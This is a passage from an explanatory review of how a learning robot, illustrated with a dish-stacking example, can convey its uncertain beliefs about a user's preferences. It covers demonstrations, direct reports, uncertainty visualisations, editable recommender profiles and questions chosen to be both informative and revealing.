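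In theory, both sets of demonstrations conveyed the same information, since both left the same range of possible weights. The difference in scores must come from how people understood them. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have been too surprising to grasp. Plain examples appear to work better when a robot's user mainly needs to predict routine behaviour, while surprising ones help with unusual cases.

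The method also never checks what the viewer has understood. A follow-up, *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024), adds tests between demonstrations. It updates its model of the viewer as it goes and selects the next demonstration to fill the gaps in understanding that the tests reveal.

### Showing the alternative next to the original

An agent can show its behaviour next to an alternative, so that the viewer no longer has to imagine what the agent decided against. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, take a stretch of behaviour, construct an alternative that branches off from it, and display both with the average reward each receives. In their illustration, a car that drives straight gets +4 and a car that swerves towards the next lane gets +2, so the viewer can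 guess that the reward function penalises swerving. The method works for any reward function, including a neural network.

Many alternatives would teach the viewer little, so the algorithm scores each pair on six criteria:

- *Validity*: the two rewards differ a lot.
- *Proximity*: the two paths are otherwise similar.
- *Diversity*: the pair adds something to the pairs already shown.
- *State importance*: the paths separate at a moment when the choice of action matters.
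- *Realisticness*: the alternative is something that an agent with this reward might plausibly do.
- *Sparsity*: both paths are short.

Wehner and colleagues tested the method on a reward function learned from 1,000 demonstrations in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. A neural network stood in for the human viewer. It was trained on 800 pairs and then predicted the rewards of new trajectories. It learned much more from the selected pairs than from random ones, so the explanations were informative. They also left out a good deal, since the correlation between the predictions and the true rewards was at most 0.60. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including noise in the learned reward function.

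The experiment is weak evidence of how much a person would learn. Nobody will watch 800 pairs, and a person can follow only a few features at once, whereas this network weighed 46. Validity had the strongest link to how much the network learned and sparsity had almost none, but Wehner and colleagues warn that people may well benefit from short examples.

An agent that is still learning would also have to decide which reward to display. The dish robot thinks that height matters a lot to its user but doesn't know in which direction, since the high path scores −0.6 under A and +0.6 under B. If the robot averages the rewards over its belief, the low path scores 0 and the high path scores −0.005, and a viewer would conclude that height hardly matters. The robot should show both scores for the high path instead of their average. The average is a fair guide for stacking, where leaving the plates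 off the stack scores −0.79.

### What it costs

The robot has to solve a planning problem for every θ it samples, and solve them all again when an answer changes its belief. For a robot arm or a car, each problem can require a substantial search. Habibian and colleagues reduce this work by first building a library of trajectories from random variations on a starting path. The robot then only has to score these trajectories to find the best one for a given θ, but it can't show any behaviour that the library lacks.

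Counterfactuals take longer to generate because the algorithm also has to search for a good alternative. Wehner and colleagues' best method took about 15 seconds per explanation, even in a small grid world. A faster method took 5.5 seconds but produced less informative pairs. Both methods have to return the environment to an earlier state and continue differently from there, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible in a real kitchen.

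The user's time is likely to be scarcer than the computer's. If one load takes 20 seconds, watching ten trajectories drawn at random from the dish robot's belief takes more than three minutes, and there is a 91% chance that none of them comes from C. Showing every distinct behaviour once, with its probability, would take one minute. This works only when there are few distinct behaviours. Ten features with two possibilities each would allow 1,024 combinations, so the robot would have to show only the most likely and the most harmful ones.

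Carrying out the behaviour can also be dangerous. A user has most reason to see the mistakes a robot might make, but the robot should not make them with real plates or in real traffic. Huang and colleagues could show their car cutting in front of another driver because both cars were simulated. Animation and video can safely replace a real demonstration, provided that the simulated robot moves as the real one would. The dish robot could also rehearse the high path with an empty gripper, which would safely show the height but not whether the robot could keep hold of the plates.

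## How can the agent report its belief about preferences directly?

Instead of putting away a load of dishes, the robot could tell its user: "You want the plates stacked. You also care how high I carry them, but I don't know yet whether you prefer low or high." The user can read that in a few seconds, and the robot doesn't put any plates at risk. Demonstrations alone can't show whether the robot is still unsure about height or has concluded that height doesn't matter, but this message makes clear that it is unsure.

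There is a strong case for a *direct report*, which describes the preference weights themselves instead of the behaviour they lead to. The robot already has a large sample of plausible weight vectors, so it can summarise them with simple averages, without solving any planning problems. The report can be very short, and it can state probabilities that a user would otherwise have to estimate by watching many runs. However, a short summary leaves information out, and readers may misinterpret what it includes.

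### From the whole belief to one sentence

After one answer, the dish robot could report its belief in any of these forms, from the fullest to the most compressed:

| Form | The dish robot's report |
|---|---|
| Full distribution | (−0.6, −0.8): 49.5%; (0.6, −0.8): 49.5%; (−0.6, 0.8): 0.9% |
| Mean and spread of each weight | Height −0.01 ± 0.60; stacking distance −0.79 ± 0.15 |
| Ranked subset of features | Most important: stacking distance |
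| Abstraction that merges features | "You care about neat handling" |
| Sentence naming what is uncertain | "I don't know whether you want the plates carried low or high" |

The full distribution fits on one line only because the example has three candidates. A real belief might consist of thousands of weight vectors. With two weights, θ has length 1, so every candidate is a point on a circle, and software could still draw the belief by shading the more likely points. With three weights, the candidates lie on a sphere, and with ten, no single picture can show the whole distribution.

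Sanneman and Shah describe three ways to explain a reward function: giving the full set of weights, giving a subset of the features, or using abstractions. They expect these methods to suit tasks with a few features that people can interpret. An agent that is still learning also has to include its uncertainty in whichever explanation it gives.

A robot can report what it has learned by filling in sentence templates. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a robot that does this. When a person asks when it inspects a part, it answers that it does so when the part is the wrong size or shape. With a later system, the person can reply, for example by telling the robot not to inspect parts based on size, and the robot temporarily changes its behaviour. A template for preferences could be as simple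 as "I don't know yet whether you want [feature] to be [low] or [high]", filled in with the feature the robot has most to learn about.

The agent can also report its belief without words, for example through touch. In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022), people guided a robot arm through a task while a soft display let them feel how uncertain the robot was. They tried to identify the part of the task where it was unsure, then demonstrated only that part again.

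### When an average hides a strong preference

The mean and spread are the obvious summary for a statistician, and for the dish robot's height weight they are badly misleading. The mean is

0.495 × (−0.6) + 0.495 × 0.6 + 0.009 × (−0.6) = −0.005

which rounds to −0.01. A weight of zero means that a feature makes no difference to the person, so a reader who sees −0.01 next to −0.79 will probably conclude that only stacking matters. But the height weight is either −0.6 or 0.6 under every candidate, so the robot is certain that height matters. Averaging has cancelled out the two directions, as it did with the reward of the high path.

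The spread of 0.60 is a warning but, as in the behaviour summary, it isn't enough to recover the truth. A robot that considered every height weight from −1 to 1 equally likely would report 0.00 ± 0.58, which looks nearly the same. That robot would give a one-in-five chance to weights between −0.2 and 0.2, so it wouldn't know whether height was important. *Raincloud plots*, a tutorial on displaying data, makes the similar criticism that bar charts with error bars can obscure differences between distributions.

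The remedy is to report the size of a weight separately from its direction:

size = mean over θ of |θ_i|

direction = probability that θ_i is negative

| | Size | Chance that the user wants less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying height | 0.60 | 50% |
| Stacking distance | 0.80 | 99% |

The robot could tell its user, "Carrying height matters to you, but I don't know yet whether you want the plates low or high. The two look about equally likely. I'm about 99% sure that you want them stacked." If the robot had learned that height was unimportant, the size would be close to zero, and it would say, "Carrying height makes little difference to you." If it had never asked, it should say, "I don't know yet whether carrying height matters to you." The mean could be near zero in all three cases, so the user couldn't distinguish them from the mean alone.

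The same mistake can make a ranked list misleading. If the robot ranks features by the size of their mean weight, height scores 0.005 and would fall off the list in any task with more features. If it ranks them by the typical size of their weights, height scores 0.60 and stays near the top. A user who wants to know what to teach needs a third ranking, which starts with the features the robot has most to learn about and puts height ahead of stacking.

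### What a list of weights asks of its reader

The more features there are, the more the person has to read. A robot with ten features would have to report ten means and ten spreads, plus 45 correlations if it also reported how each pair of weights is related. Sanneman and Shah point out that people may find it hard to reason about many features at once, which is the reason to show only some features or merge them.

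Few reports would include correlations between weights, but they can affect what is worth teaching. Before it received its first answer, the dish robot gave A, B and C a probability of a third each. Taken separately, the weights then imply a 67% chance that the user wants the plates low and a 67% chance that they want them stacked. Those two figures omit the fact that B, the only candidate who wants the plates high, also wants them stacked. If the robot had asked about height, an answer of "high" would have raised its confidence about stacking from 67% to about 95%, and an answer of "low" would have cut it to 51%. A user who saw only the two percentages would have no reason to expect either change.

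Readers also have to work out what behaviour the weights imply. Suppose a vase blocks the low path to the stack, so the robot must either carry the plates high and stack them, (1,0), or carry them low and leave them elsewhere, (0,1). Under weights A, the first option scores −0.6 and the second −0.8, so the robot would carry them high. Someone who had read "you want the plates low and stacked" could easily guess wrong. The calculation is simple with two features and two options, but a real task may involve dozens of steps.

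The weights depend on the units of the features. If the robot measured height in centimetres instead of metres, the weight on height would shrink a hundredfold relative to the other weight, with no change in behaviour. Ranking features by weight therefore makes sense only if the designer has put them on comparable scales. Some differences between weights don't affect behaviour at all, and a reader may waste effort trying to interpret them.

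If the reward is a neural network, there may be no features to list. The robot could instead fit a simpler reward to the network's output. It would score many trajectories with the network, then find the weights on height, stacking distance and other nameable features that best reproduce the scores. Sanneman and Shah planned something similar for their abstractions, choosing the concepts in advance and learning the weights by regression. Because the report then describes an approximation of the reward, the robot should also tell the user how closely the approximation fits.

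### Merging features without losing too much

A robot that measures a cup's tilt, speed and jerkiness might report that its user wants "gentle" handling. This is easier to read than three weights, but somebody has to decide which details to merge. Sanneman and colleagues treat that decision as an *information bottleneck* problem, which a computer can solve.

Let X be the features of a situation, Y its reward, and Z the group that the explanation puts it in. The best grouping maximises

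I(Y; Z) − λ I(X; Z)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. The first term, *informativeness*, measures how much information the group gives about the reward. The second, *complexity*, measures how much detail about the features the grouping preserves, and so roughly how much the reader has to take in. The number λ (written β in the paper) sets the penalty on complexity. As λ rises, the method merges more situations with similar rewards.

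Informativeness doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones, so the paper judges explanations by *distortion* instead. Distortion is the average squared error of the best possible guess at the reward by someone who knows only the group.

The dish task is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the user's weights are known to be A, so the four trajectories (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) have rewards of 0, −0.6, −0.8 and −1.4. Assume also that all four are equally common.

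| Grouping | Complexity in bits | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 0.25 |
| Low or high | 1 | 0.16 |
| Stacked or not | 1 | 0.09 |
| Both right, one wrong, both wrong | 1.5 | 0.005 |
| All four separate | 2 | 0 |

Dividing the trajectories by height and dividing them by stacking each give the reader one bit of information, but the division by stacking gives a better idea of the reward. The number of faults indicates the reward almost as accurately as the full list of faults, because carrying the plates high and leaving them off the stack are about equally bad.

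Sanneman and colleagues tested people with the same kind of contrast. In one experiment, the reward varied across the squares of a five-by-five grid, and participants saw a heat map that divided the grid into one to eight regions. Some maps grouped squares by reward, while others were equally complex but had higher distortion because they grouped squares by something less relevant, such as column. Participants then ranked features by importance, drew the path they thought would earn the most, and filled in a standard questionnaire about mental workload.

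The researchers analysed data from 45 people. When the rewards were scattered at random, higher distortion went with worse rankings (a correlation of −0.83) and worse paths (−0.68), and higher complexity went with more workload (0.53). When the rewards fell off steadily with distance from one square, the correlations were −0.97 for rankings, −0.63 for paths and 0.23 for workload. The last was not significant by itself, but all three relationships were significant in an analysis of both grids together.

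A second experiment, with another 45 people, tied rewards to colours. Greater distortion again went with worse rankings, but less strongly (−0.47 and −0.40), and it had no reliable link to the quality of people's paths. Sanneman and colleagues suggest two reasons: some participants found the best path by luck, and participants had to translate between the heat map of colours and the separate grid where they planned their paths. Readers of the dish robot's weights would have the same difficulty translating them to the case of the vase.

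These results suggest deciding how much workload the user can handle, then finding the most accurate grouping within that limit. But the method computed its groups from the true reward, which a learning robot doesn't have. If the dish robot used its average reward instead, which is almost the same for low and high carrying, the method would merge the two with almost no distortion. The explanation would then hide what the user most needs to teach. A learning robot should therefore keep a feature out of any group while it is still unsure which direction the user prefers.

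### How people read uncertainty

Telling people how sure a machine is can improve their decisions, as it did in an experiment reported in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023). But the format makes a big difference. Intervals like "± 0.60" are among the most common formats, and *MetaExplorer* (2023) cites a series of papers that found people widely misinterpret them.

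Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, tested an animated alternative. Each frame of a *hypothetical outcome plot* shows one possible outcome, drawn at random from the distribution. They showed 288 people invented measurements of chemicals in seawater. A third saw the animation, a third error bars, and a third violin plots, which are wider where values are more common. Among other things, participants estimated how often a sample would contain more of chemical B than of chemical A.

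People who saw the animation were off by 9 to 13 percentage points on average, compared with 35 to 63 points for those who saw the static plots. The gap was widest when the two chemicals rose and fell together, with an average error of 10 points for the animation, 60 for error bars and 63 for violin plots. That comparison was uneven because the static plots contained no information about the correlation, but a report that gives only the mean and spread of each preference weight has the same defect. People did worse with the animation on some simpler tasks, such as estimating the average of a single quantity that varied a lot.

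In the dish robot's version, each frame would show two bars, one for each weight in a sampled θ. The height bar would jump between −0.6 and 0.6 and never stop near zero, so hardly any viewers would think height was unimportant. They would also see which values of the two weights occur together. In the study, each frame lasted 0.4 seconds and participants let a median of 89 frames play. A viewer who did the same would watch for about 36 seconds and still have a 44% chance of never seeing candidate C.

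A still picture may be better for people in a hurry. Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When (ish) is My Bus?*, designed one for a phone app that predicts bus arrivals. Their *quantile dotplot* shows a distribution as a small number of equally likely outcomes, each drawn as a dot. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance, so the reader can estimate a probability by counting dots.

In a test with 541 people, estimates of a 50% chance had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points when people saw a plot with 20 dots and 13 when they saw a smooth curve. A plot with 100 dots was no better than the curve, perhaps because people gave up counting. Participants were more confident with 20 dots, and their confidence was somewhat related to their accuracy, but they found the curve more attractive.

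The dish robot's plot for height would have ten dots at −0.6, ten at 0.6 and none in between. The plot for stacking would have all 20 dots at −0.8, since a 0.9% possibility is too small to be shown by a dot. If that possibility could lead to serious harm, the robot would have to mention it separately.

Pictures may also convey uncertainty better than sentences. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) found that people made better decisions about buses with dotplots or curves of cumulative probability than with a written statement of the uncertainty. How well the written version worked depended on which probability it stated. This is a reason to test a robot's phrasing on users, even when the phrasing is accurate.

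Most respondents in the study by Kay and colleagues liked the idea of seeing uncertainty, but a minority actively didn't want it. Five feared that seeing it would make them responsible for a wrong decision they could otherwise blame on the app. A household robot could accommodate such users by mentioning its doubts only when their answer would change what it does.

### Reading the odds and watching them play out

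One user could read that there is a 0.9% chance they want the plates kept apart, and another could in principle learn the same odds by watching the robot act out preferences drawn from its belief. Research on gambling suggests that the two users would act on those odds differently.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between simple gambles. Half of them read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half could press two buttons as often as they liked to sample outcomes before making a choice that counted. When the options were a 10% chance of 32 points or 3 points for sure, 48% of the readers and 20% of the samplers took the gamble. When the options were an 80% chance of 4 points or 3 points for sure, 36% of the readers and 88% of the samplers took the gamble. Over six problems, the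 two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. The readers chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while the samplers chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were.

This is partly because people sample very little. The median participant looked at 15 outcomes per problem, and 18 of the 25 samplers who faced the 10% gamble never saw it pay out. Researchers have since disagreed about whether small samples explain the whole gap. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that it comes from unrepresentative samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that people underweight rare events more than sampling error would predict. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, describe the differences between choices from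 description and choices from experience as systematic.

Unlucky samples are a problem for a robot's user, however much of the effect they explain. A handful of runs drawn from the dish robot's belief will usually leave out candidate C, while a written report can always include it. The report's reader may then worry too much about a 0.9% chance. That is better than overlooking it if the rare behaviour could break something, but otherwise it is a nuisance. All of this is extrapolated from students who were choosing between gambles for small sums, not teaching a robot.

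### Profiles that users can read and edit

Direct reports have been used most in recommender systems, which infer what people like from what they watch, buy or play. These systems usually store a user's tastes as a long list of numbers that the user can't interpret. A newer kind describes them in a short, plain-language text and bases its recommendations on that text.

According to *SteerEval* (2026), most studies have found such systems about as accurate as conventional ones, and sometimes more accurate, but the systems' main purpose is to let people inspect what has been inferred about them. People can also correct these inferences, for example by deleting a wrongly inferred dislike or adding an interest in horror films (*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, 2026). The user reads the same text that the recommender uses, so the report is less likely to differ from the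 preferences behind it than when a robot summarises its weights in a separate step.

A written profile may still describe the user poorly. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) had language models write profiles of 64 employees of the music service Deezer from their listening histories. Each participant rated 12 profiles of themselves and five of other people, mixed together and unlabelled. They rated their own higher. But people with narrow tastes recognised themselves more readily than people with broad ones, and profiles based on more rap got lower ratings even after the researchers adjusted for participants' tastes. The choice of language model made a significant difference, while the length of the listening history did not.

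A profile that people recognise themselves in may not be the most useful one. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a user study of music recommendation that found only a weak correlation between how representative a profile seemed and how well it worked for recommending.

Meta has put an editable profile into Instagram and Facebook. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes a system that lists a user's inferred interests under short labels, such as "Reality TV". Before listing an interest, the system looks for user actions that support it. Requiring at least three supporting actions, instead of none, raised the share of interests that matched a reference profile from 69.9% to 77.4%, but cut the share of the reference profile that the system recovered from 46.2% to 28.7%. The designers chose the stricter rule, so the user sees a shorter list with fewer mistakes.

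When 393 users rated 7,261 of the listed interests, they judged about 88.5% accurate. Of the entries they rejected, 41% reflected things they had viewed without being interested, and another 29% were passing interests. In both cases, the system had correctly recorded what people did but drawn the wrong conclusion about what they wanted. Only the users could point out these errors, and they had to see the list to do so.

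Corrections are worthwhile only if the system acts on them. When Instagram users added interests, the average user received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway, so the researchers took a random group of users and removed the parts of the system that respond to added interests. The same-day match rate fell by 33.5 percentage points.

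Users liked the matching videos more often than their other recommendations (11.55% against 9.90%), but they skipped them slightly more often and spent 10% less time on them. The comparison was not randomised, so the videos may have differed in other ways. Still, what people ask for can differ from what holds their attention, and an agent has to decide which to learn from.

CLEAR stores edits separately from its own inferences and gives them precedence until the user changes them. A Bayesian robot could do the same, or it could treat an edit as more evidence. Suppose the dish robot's user reads the report and replies "high". If the robot treats this like an answer to its question about height, its probability for B rises from 50% to 95%, and later answers could bring it down again. If it treats the reply as final, no later inference can undo the correction, but a mistyped reply will also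 remain in effect until the user notices it.

Even an accurate profile of a user may not fit a particular request. *VIBE-Bench* (2026), a test for personalised language models, distinguishes the user's profile, which stays the same across requests, from what the user wants in a given request. The dish robot's user may usually want the plates carried low but want them high tonight because there are glasses on the counter. The robot would do better to report "You usually want the plates carried low" and let the user add the exception.

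## What do the agent's questions reveal about what it knows?

A robot that asks preference queries also shows the user possible behaviours, because the user has to watch two complete trajectories before answering. Habibian and colleagues call this *implicit communication* in a 2023 review and note that it is usually an unplanned side effect of learning. In one system they reviewed, people learning to walk with a robotic exoskeleton felt the options instead of watching them, by trying out each gait the robot asked about.

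*Here's What I've Learned* aims to control what a robot's questions reveal about its beliefs. Habibian and colleagues propose that people assume the robot is unsure about the features that vary within a question and has learned the ones that stay the same. If so, a robot can convey its beliefs through questions it was going to ask anyway, but it can also give a false impression by accident.

### How an informative question misleads

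An *informative question* is one chosen to maximize information gain. When the dish robot asks about height, it can stack the plates in both options or leave them unstacked in both. Both versions yield 0.725 bits, because leaving the plates unstacked changes the reward of both options by the same amount. A robot that chooses questions only by information gain may therefore ask the version that makes it look unsure about stacking.

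Habibian and colleagues use a different example, in which one path stays low and stacks the plates while the other stays high and doesn't. Both features vary, so an onlooker would think the robot was unsure about both. This mixed question would give the dish robot only 0.16 bits of information, since most users would choose the stacked plates whatever they thought about height. But a real robot picks from a limited set of questions, and a mixed one may be the best available. For their in-person studies, the researchers made that set by adding random noise to a starting path and pairing the results at random, so the two options would usually differ in several ways.

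### A model of the person watching

To avoid misleading the user, the robot has to predict what they will conclude from a question. It is trying to convey its true behaviour summary, z* = (μ, σ), which is the mean and spread of the features of its deployment behaviour. The user's belief, b_H(z), is the probability they give to each summary z the robot might have.

Habibian and colleagues simplify this belief in two ways. They assume that the user remembers only the last k questions, and that the user thinks the robot's learning stood still during those questions. The user's own answers then drop out of the calculation, and Bayes' rule gives:

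b_H(z) ∝ P(z) × P(Q₁ | z) × … × P(Q_k | z)

P(z) is what the user thought before the k questions. P(Q | z) is how likely the user thinks a robot with summary z would be to ask question Q:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the mean and spread of the features shown in the question. When the question shows two trajectories, the user in this model takes the midpoint between them (μ_Q) as the robot's best guess and half the gap (σ_Q) as its uncertainty.

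The dish robot shows how this works. Treat its stacking preference as settled, so that its true summary is a height of 0.5 ± 0.5 and a stacking distance of 0 ± 0. Suppose the user starts out thinking that five summaries are equally likely. The mixed question has a midpoint of 0.5 and a half-gap of 0.5 on both features. This exactly matches a robot that has learned neither preference, which gets a likelihood of exp(0) = 1. It differs from the true summary by 0.5 in two of the four numbers, so the truth gets exp(−0.5) = 0.61. Repeating this for every summary and dividing by the total gives the user's new belief:

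| What the user thinks the robot has learned | Low or high, both stacked | Low or high, both off the stack | Low and stacked, or high and off the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stack, but not how high to carry (true) | 34% | 14% | 19% |
| Neither preference | 21% | 24% | 31% |
| To carry low, but not whether to stack | 12% | 14% | 19% |
| To carry low and stack | 21% | 9% | 12% |
| To keep plates off the stack, but not how high to carry | 12% | 39% | 19% |

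Only the first question makes the truth the user's best guess. After the second, their best guess is that the robot has learned the opposite of what they asked for. The first question is weak evidence by itself, but three like it in a row would raise the probability the user gives to the truth from 20% to 65%, if they remember all three.

The model leaves out the user's knowledge of their own answers. A user who has just chosen stacked plates has good reason to think the robot has learned about stacking, whatever it shows next. The model also adds up differences between features measured in different units, so switching from metres to centimetres would change which questions count as revealing.

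### Choosing a question for both purposes

A *revealing question* maximises b_H(z*), the probability that the user gives to the robot's true summary. In the table, the revealing question is the low and high pair with the plates stacked both times.

That question also has the most informative answer, but the two aims can conflict. Habibian and colleagues give the example of two paths, one rising from low to high and the other descending from high to low. A viewer can see that the robot is unsure about height, but the answer teaches the robot nothing if its height feature is the average over the path. The example doesn't quite fit their formula, which would favour two paths with different average heights, because paths with the same average have a spread of zero.

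The dish robot's first question is a better example. Before it has any answers, the robot is unsure about both features. It could compare (0,0) with (1,1), or (1,0) with (0,1). These pairs have the same midpoint and the same gaps, so they reveal the robot's belief equally well, but the first is worth 0.36 bits and the second 0.70. A robot that selected questions only to reveal its belief would have no way to choose between them.

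Habibian and colleagues therefore add the two aims together:

score(Q) = information gain from Q + λ × b_H(z*) after Q

At λ = 0 the robot asks purely informative questions, and when λ is very large it asks purely revealing ones. With λ = 1, the dish robot's options after its first answer score as follows:

| Question | Information gain | User's belief in the truth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or high, both stacked | 0.725 | 0.339 | 1.064 |
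| Low or high, both off the stack | 0.725 | 0.143 | 0.868 |
| Low and stacked, or high and off the stack | 0.156 | 0.190 | 0.346 |

Here any λ above zero breaks the tie in favor of the question that makes the robot easier to understand, and the robot learns just as quickly. In other cases the robot has to give up some information, and λ sets how much. λ has no natural value because the formula adds bits to a probability. Habibian and colleagues suggest starting with λ = 1 and assuming people remember at least three questions.

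### Why the questions become purely revealing

A robot that uses this score asks its most informative questions at the start and moves towards purely revealing ones. Habibian and colleagues prove this on two assumptions: the person's preferences never change, and the person always picks the option with the higher reward. The proof has three steps:

1. Under these assumptions, an answer never leaves the robot knowing less, and the same question is worth no more later than it was earlier. In mathematical terms, information gain is *monotone* and *submodular*.
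2. The information gain from each new question therefore falls towards zero.
3. Once it is close to zero, the term λ × b_H(z*) decides which question scores highest, so the robot asks the most revealing one.

The second step needs more support, since diminishing returns could level off above zero. That can't happen here because the robot can't gain more information than it lacked at the start. The dish robot began with 1.585 bits of uncertainty, so it can't gain 0.1 bits per question for more than 15 questions. This argument also holds on average when people make mistakes, as long as the robot models those mistakes correctly. It doesn't depend on submodularity, which is helpful because Bıyık and colleagues found that information gain lacks the adaptive form of that property.

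The result doesn't guarantee that the robot will have learned everything by the time its questions become purely revealing. If λ is large, a question that shows the robot's uncertainty can score higher than one that would reduce it. The robot could then keep showing its user that it is unsure about height without ever learning which height they want.

A robot that has become certain will ask its user to choose between two copies of the learned trajectory, because that pair best matches a summary with no spread. A dish robot certain of weights A, for example, would offer a choice between (0,0) and (0,0). Volume removal, the older rule for choosing questions, could select the same kind of pair by mistake. Here the pair is useful because it shows the user what the robot will do once deployed. The user can see that the robot has nothing left to ask, and can object if the behaviour is wrong. Habibian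 and colleagues point out that a confident robot may well be wrong, since the person may have answered some questions incorrectly or changed their mind.

### Whether people read questions this way

Habibian and colleagues tested the idea on 50 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants watched videos of a robot arm that was learning three preferences: how high to move, how far to stay from a ball, and whether to finish above a bowl. They saw six sets of three revealing questions. The robot was unsure only about height in half of the sets, and about both height and distance from the ball in the other half. Participants weren't told which sets were which. After each set, they rated how well the robot understood each preference, from 1 (completely unsure) to 5 (fully understood).

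| What the robot was unsure about | Height | Ball | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height only | 2.71 | 4.67 | 4.15 |
| Height and ball | 2.22 | 2.17 | 3.57 |

People could tell which preferences the robot knew and which it didn't, and their ratings for the two differed significantly in every comparison (p < .001). They were less sure about some preferences than others. When the robot was unsure only about height, for example, the average rating for height was just below the midpoint of the scale. The study used only revealing questions, so it can't show whether people would have understood informative ones less well.

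A second online study, also with 50 people, tested whether one question can convey several things at once. The robot was again unsure about height and the ball. It varied both within a single question in one condition, and only one per question in the other. The ratings didn't differ significantly (p = .66). This is encouraging for situations where the robot has little time, but the study included only three preferences, and Habibian and colleagues expect people to lose track as the number grows.

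### What the simulations add

The researchers then compared four ways of choosing questions, using 100 simulated users with random preferences. One task involved the same robot arm. The other involved a car whose speed, distance from obstacles and position in the lane mattered to the user. Each user answered 20 questions and could say "I don't know" when the options were hard to separate. The final results for the robot arm were:

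| How the robot chose questions | User's error about what the robot had learned | Robot's regret | Share of "I don't know" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.69 | 0.02 | 9% |
| Informative | 0.73 | under 0.01 | 30% |
| Revealing | 0.37 | 0.02 | 18% |
| Combined (λ = 1) | 0.39 | under 0.01 | 33% |

Simulated users learned no more about the robot from informative questions than from random ones, and the robot learned no faster from revealing questions than from random ones. The combined robot did nearly as well as the best robot on both measures.

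The first column is weak evidence because the simulated users interpreted questions using the same formula that the robot was maximising, so the robot would look easy for them to understand. The regret figures are more useful because they show that the robot could ask more revealing questions without learning noticeably less, which was not guaranteed.

Habibian and colleagues also describe the combined robot's questions as slightly easier than the informative robot's, but the final figures don't support this. Simulated users were unable to answer 33% of the combined robot's questions and 30% of the informative robot's, and the difference was not significant.

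In further simulations, raising λ from 1 to 10 cut the user's error from 0.39 to 0.33 but raised the robot's regret from 0.001 to 0.008. At λ = 100, the regret was 0.020, about the same as for random questions, and the user's error was no lower than at λ = 10. Giving too much weight to revealing can therefore produce a robot that shows the user what it doesn't know but learns less from the answers.

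The simulated users' error also depended on how many questions they remembered. When they remembered only the last question, their error never fell, however many questions they saw. It fell to 0.36 when they remembered three questions and to 0.26 when they remembered ten. This is a problem for a robot designed to ask as little as possible. Habibian and colleagues observe in their 2023 review that efficient learners give people fewer chances to see what they have learned.

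### Ten people with a robot arm

In the first in-person study, ten people taught a robot arm three tasks: stacking dishes, marking a target and sorting objects onto shelves. They taught each task twice, once with informative questions and once with combined ones, without knowing which was which. Each time, the robot asked eight questions, which participants then rated on a seven-point scale. The robot then played back the best trajectory it had learned, and they rated that too.

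| Statement | Informative | Combined | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions were easy to answer | 4.12 | 5.40 | 11.12 |
| The questions revealed what the robot had learned | 3.12 | 5.22 | 27.81 |
| The questions focused on specific parts of the task | 3.72 | 4.97 | 10.55 |
| The learned behaviour matched my preferences | 5.47 | 5.92 | 1.44 |

The F statistic compares the difference between the two robots with the scatter in the ratings. The first three differences were significant (p < .01) and the last was not (p = .23). The table in the 2021 preprint by Habibian and colleagues swaps the F values for "revealed" and "focused", but the published version's table matches the text.

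The largest difference was in how revealing people found the robots. They found the combined robot much more revealing and were at least as happy with what it had learned. Its questions also moved closer to its learned trajectory as teaching went on, as the proof predicts, while the informative robot's questions often stayed far from it.

These ratings measure whether people feel they understand the robot. The second study tested whether that feeling is accurate. Ten new participants taught the arm to put a cup on a shelf. It had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to use, and whether to put the cup at the front or back. The researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, whatever answers people gave. After 12 questions, participants rated how well the robot had learned each preference, from 1 to 7.

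People were undecided about whether the informative robot had learned the shelf and the position, although it had learned both. They rated it 4.50 for the shelf and 4.15 for the position, and rated the combined robot 6.05 and 6.60. According to the paper's text and chart, people also recognised that the combined robot had not learned which cup to pick up, but they did not notice this with the informative robot.

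That last result is the most important in the study because it shows people detecting a gap in the robot's knowledge. But the published appendix contradicts it, giving the combined robot a rating of 6.75 for the cup, which would mean that people were almost certain it had learned. This is probably a copying error, since the averages and standard deviations in that row are identical to those for a separate rating of how interpretable the robot was, but the finding still has no reliable figure.

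The same ten people also taught the arm to stack dishes, and this time they could declare the robot ready to deploy after any question, up to a limit of 12. The robot's regret usually fell below 0.2, the threshold for being ready, after two to four questions. People typically deployed the combined robot after about six questions, but nobody deployed the informative robot, even after answering all 12.

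Cakmak and colleagues found that people kept teaching a robot that asked questions after it had learned the concept. An informative robot always asks about something it doesn't know, so its questions don't show people when it has learned enough. The combined robot addresses this problem because its two options grow more alike as it learns, and people seem to have taken this as a sign that they could stop. They still answered a few more questions than necessary. One participant changed their preferences several times, which made it unclear when that robot was ready.

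The statistics overstate the evidence from both in-person studies. The tests appear to treat the ratings as 80 separate observations in the first study and 40 in the second, although only ten people took part in each. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so the true p-values are probably larger. The deployment result is less affected, because the difference between about six questions and never is clear without a test.

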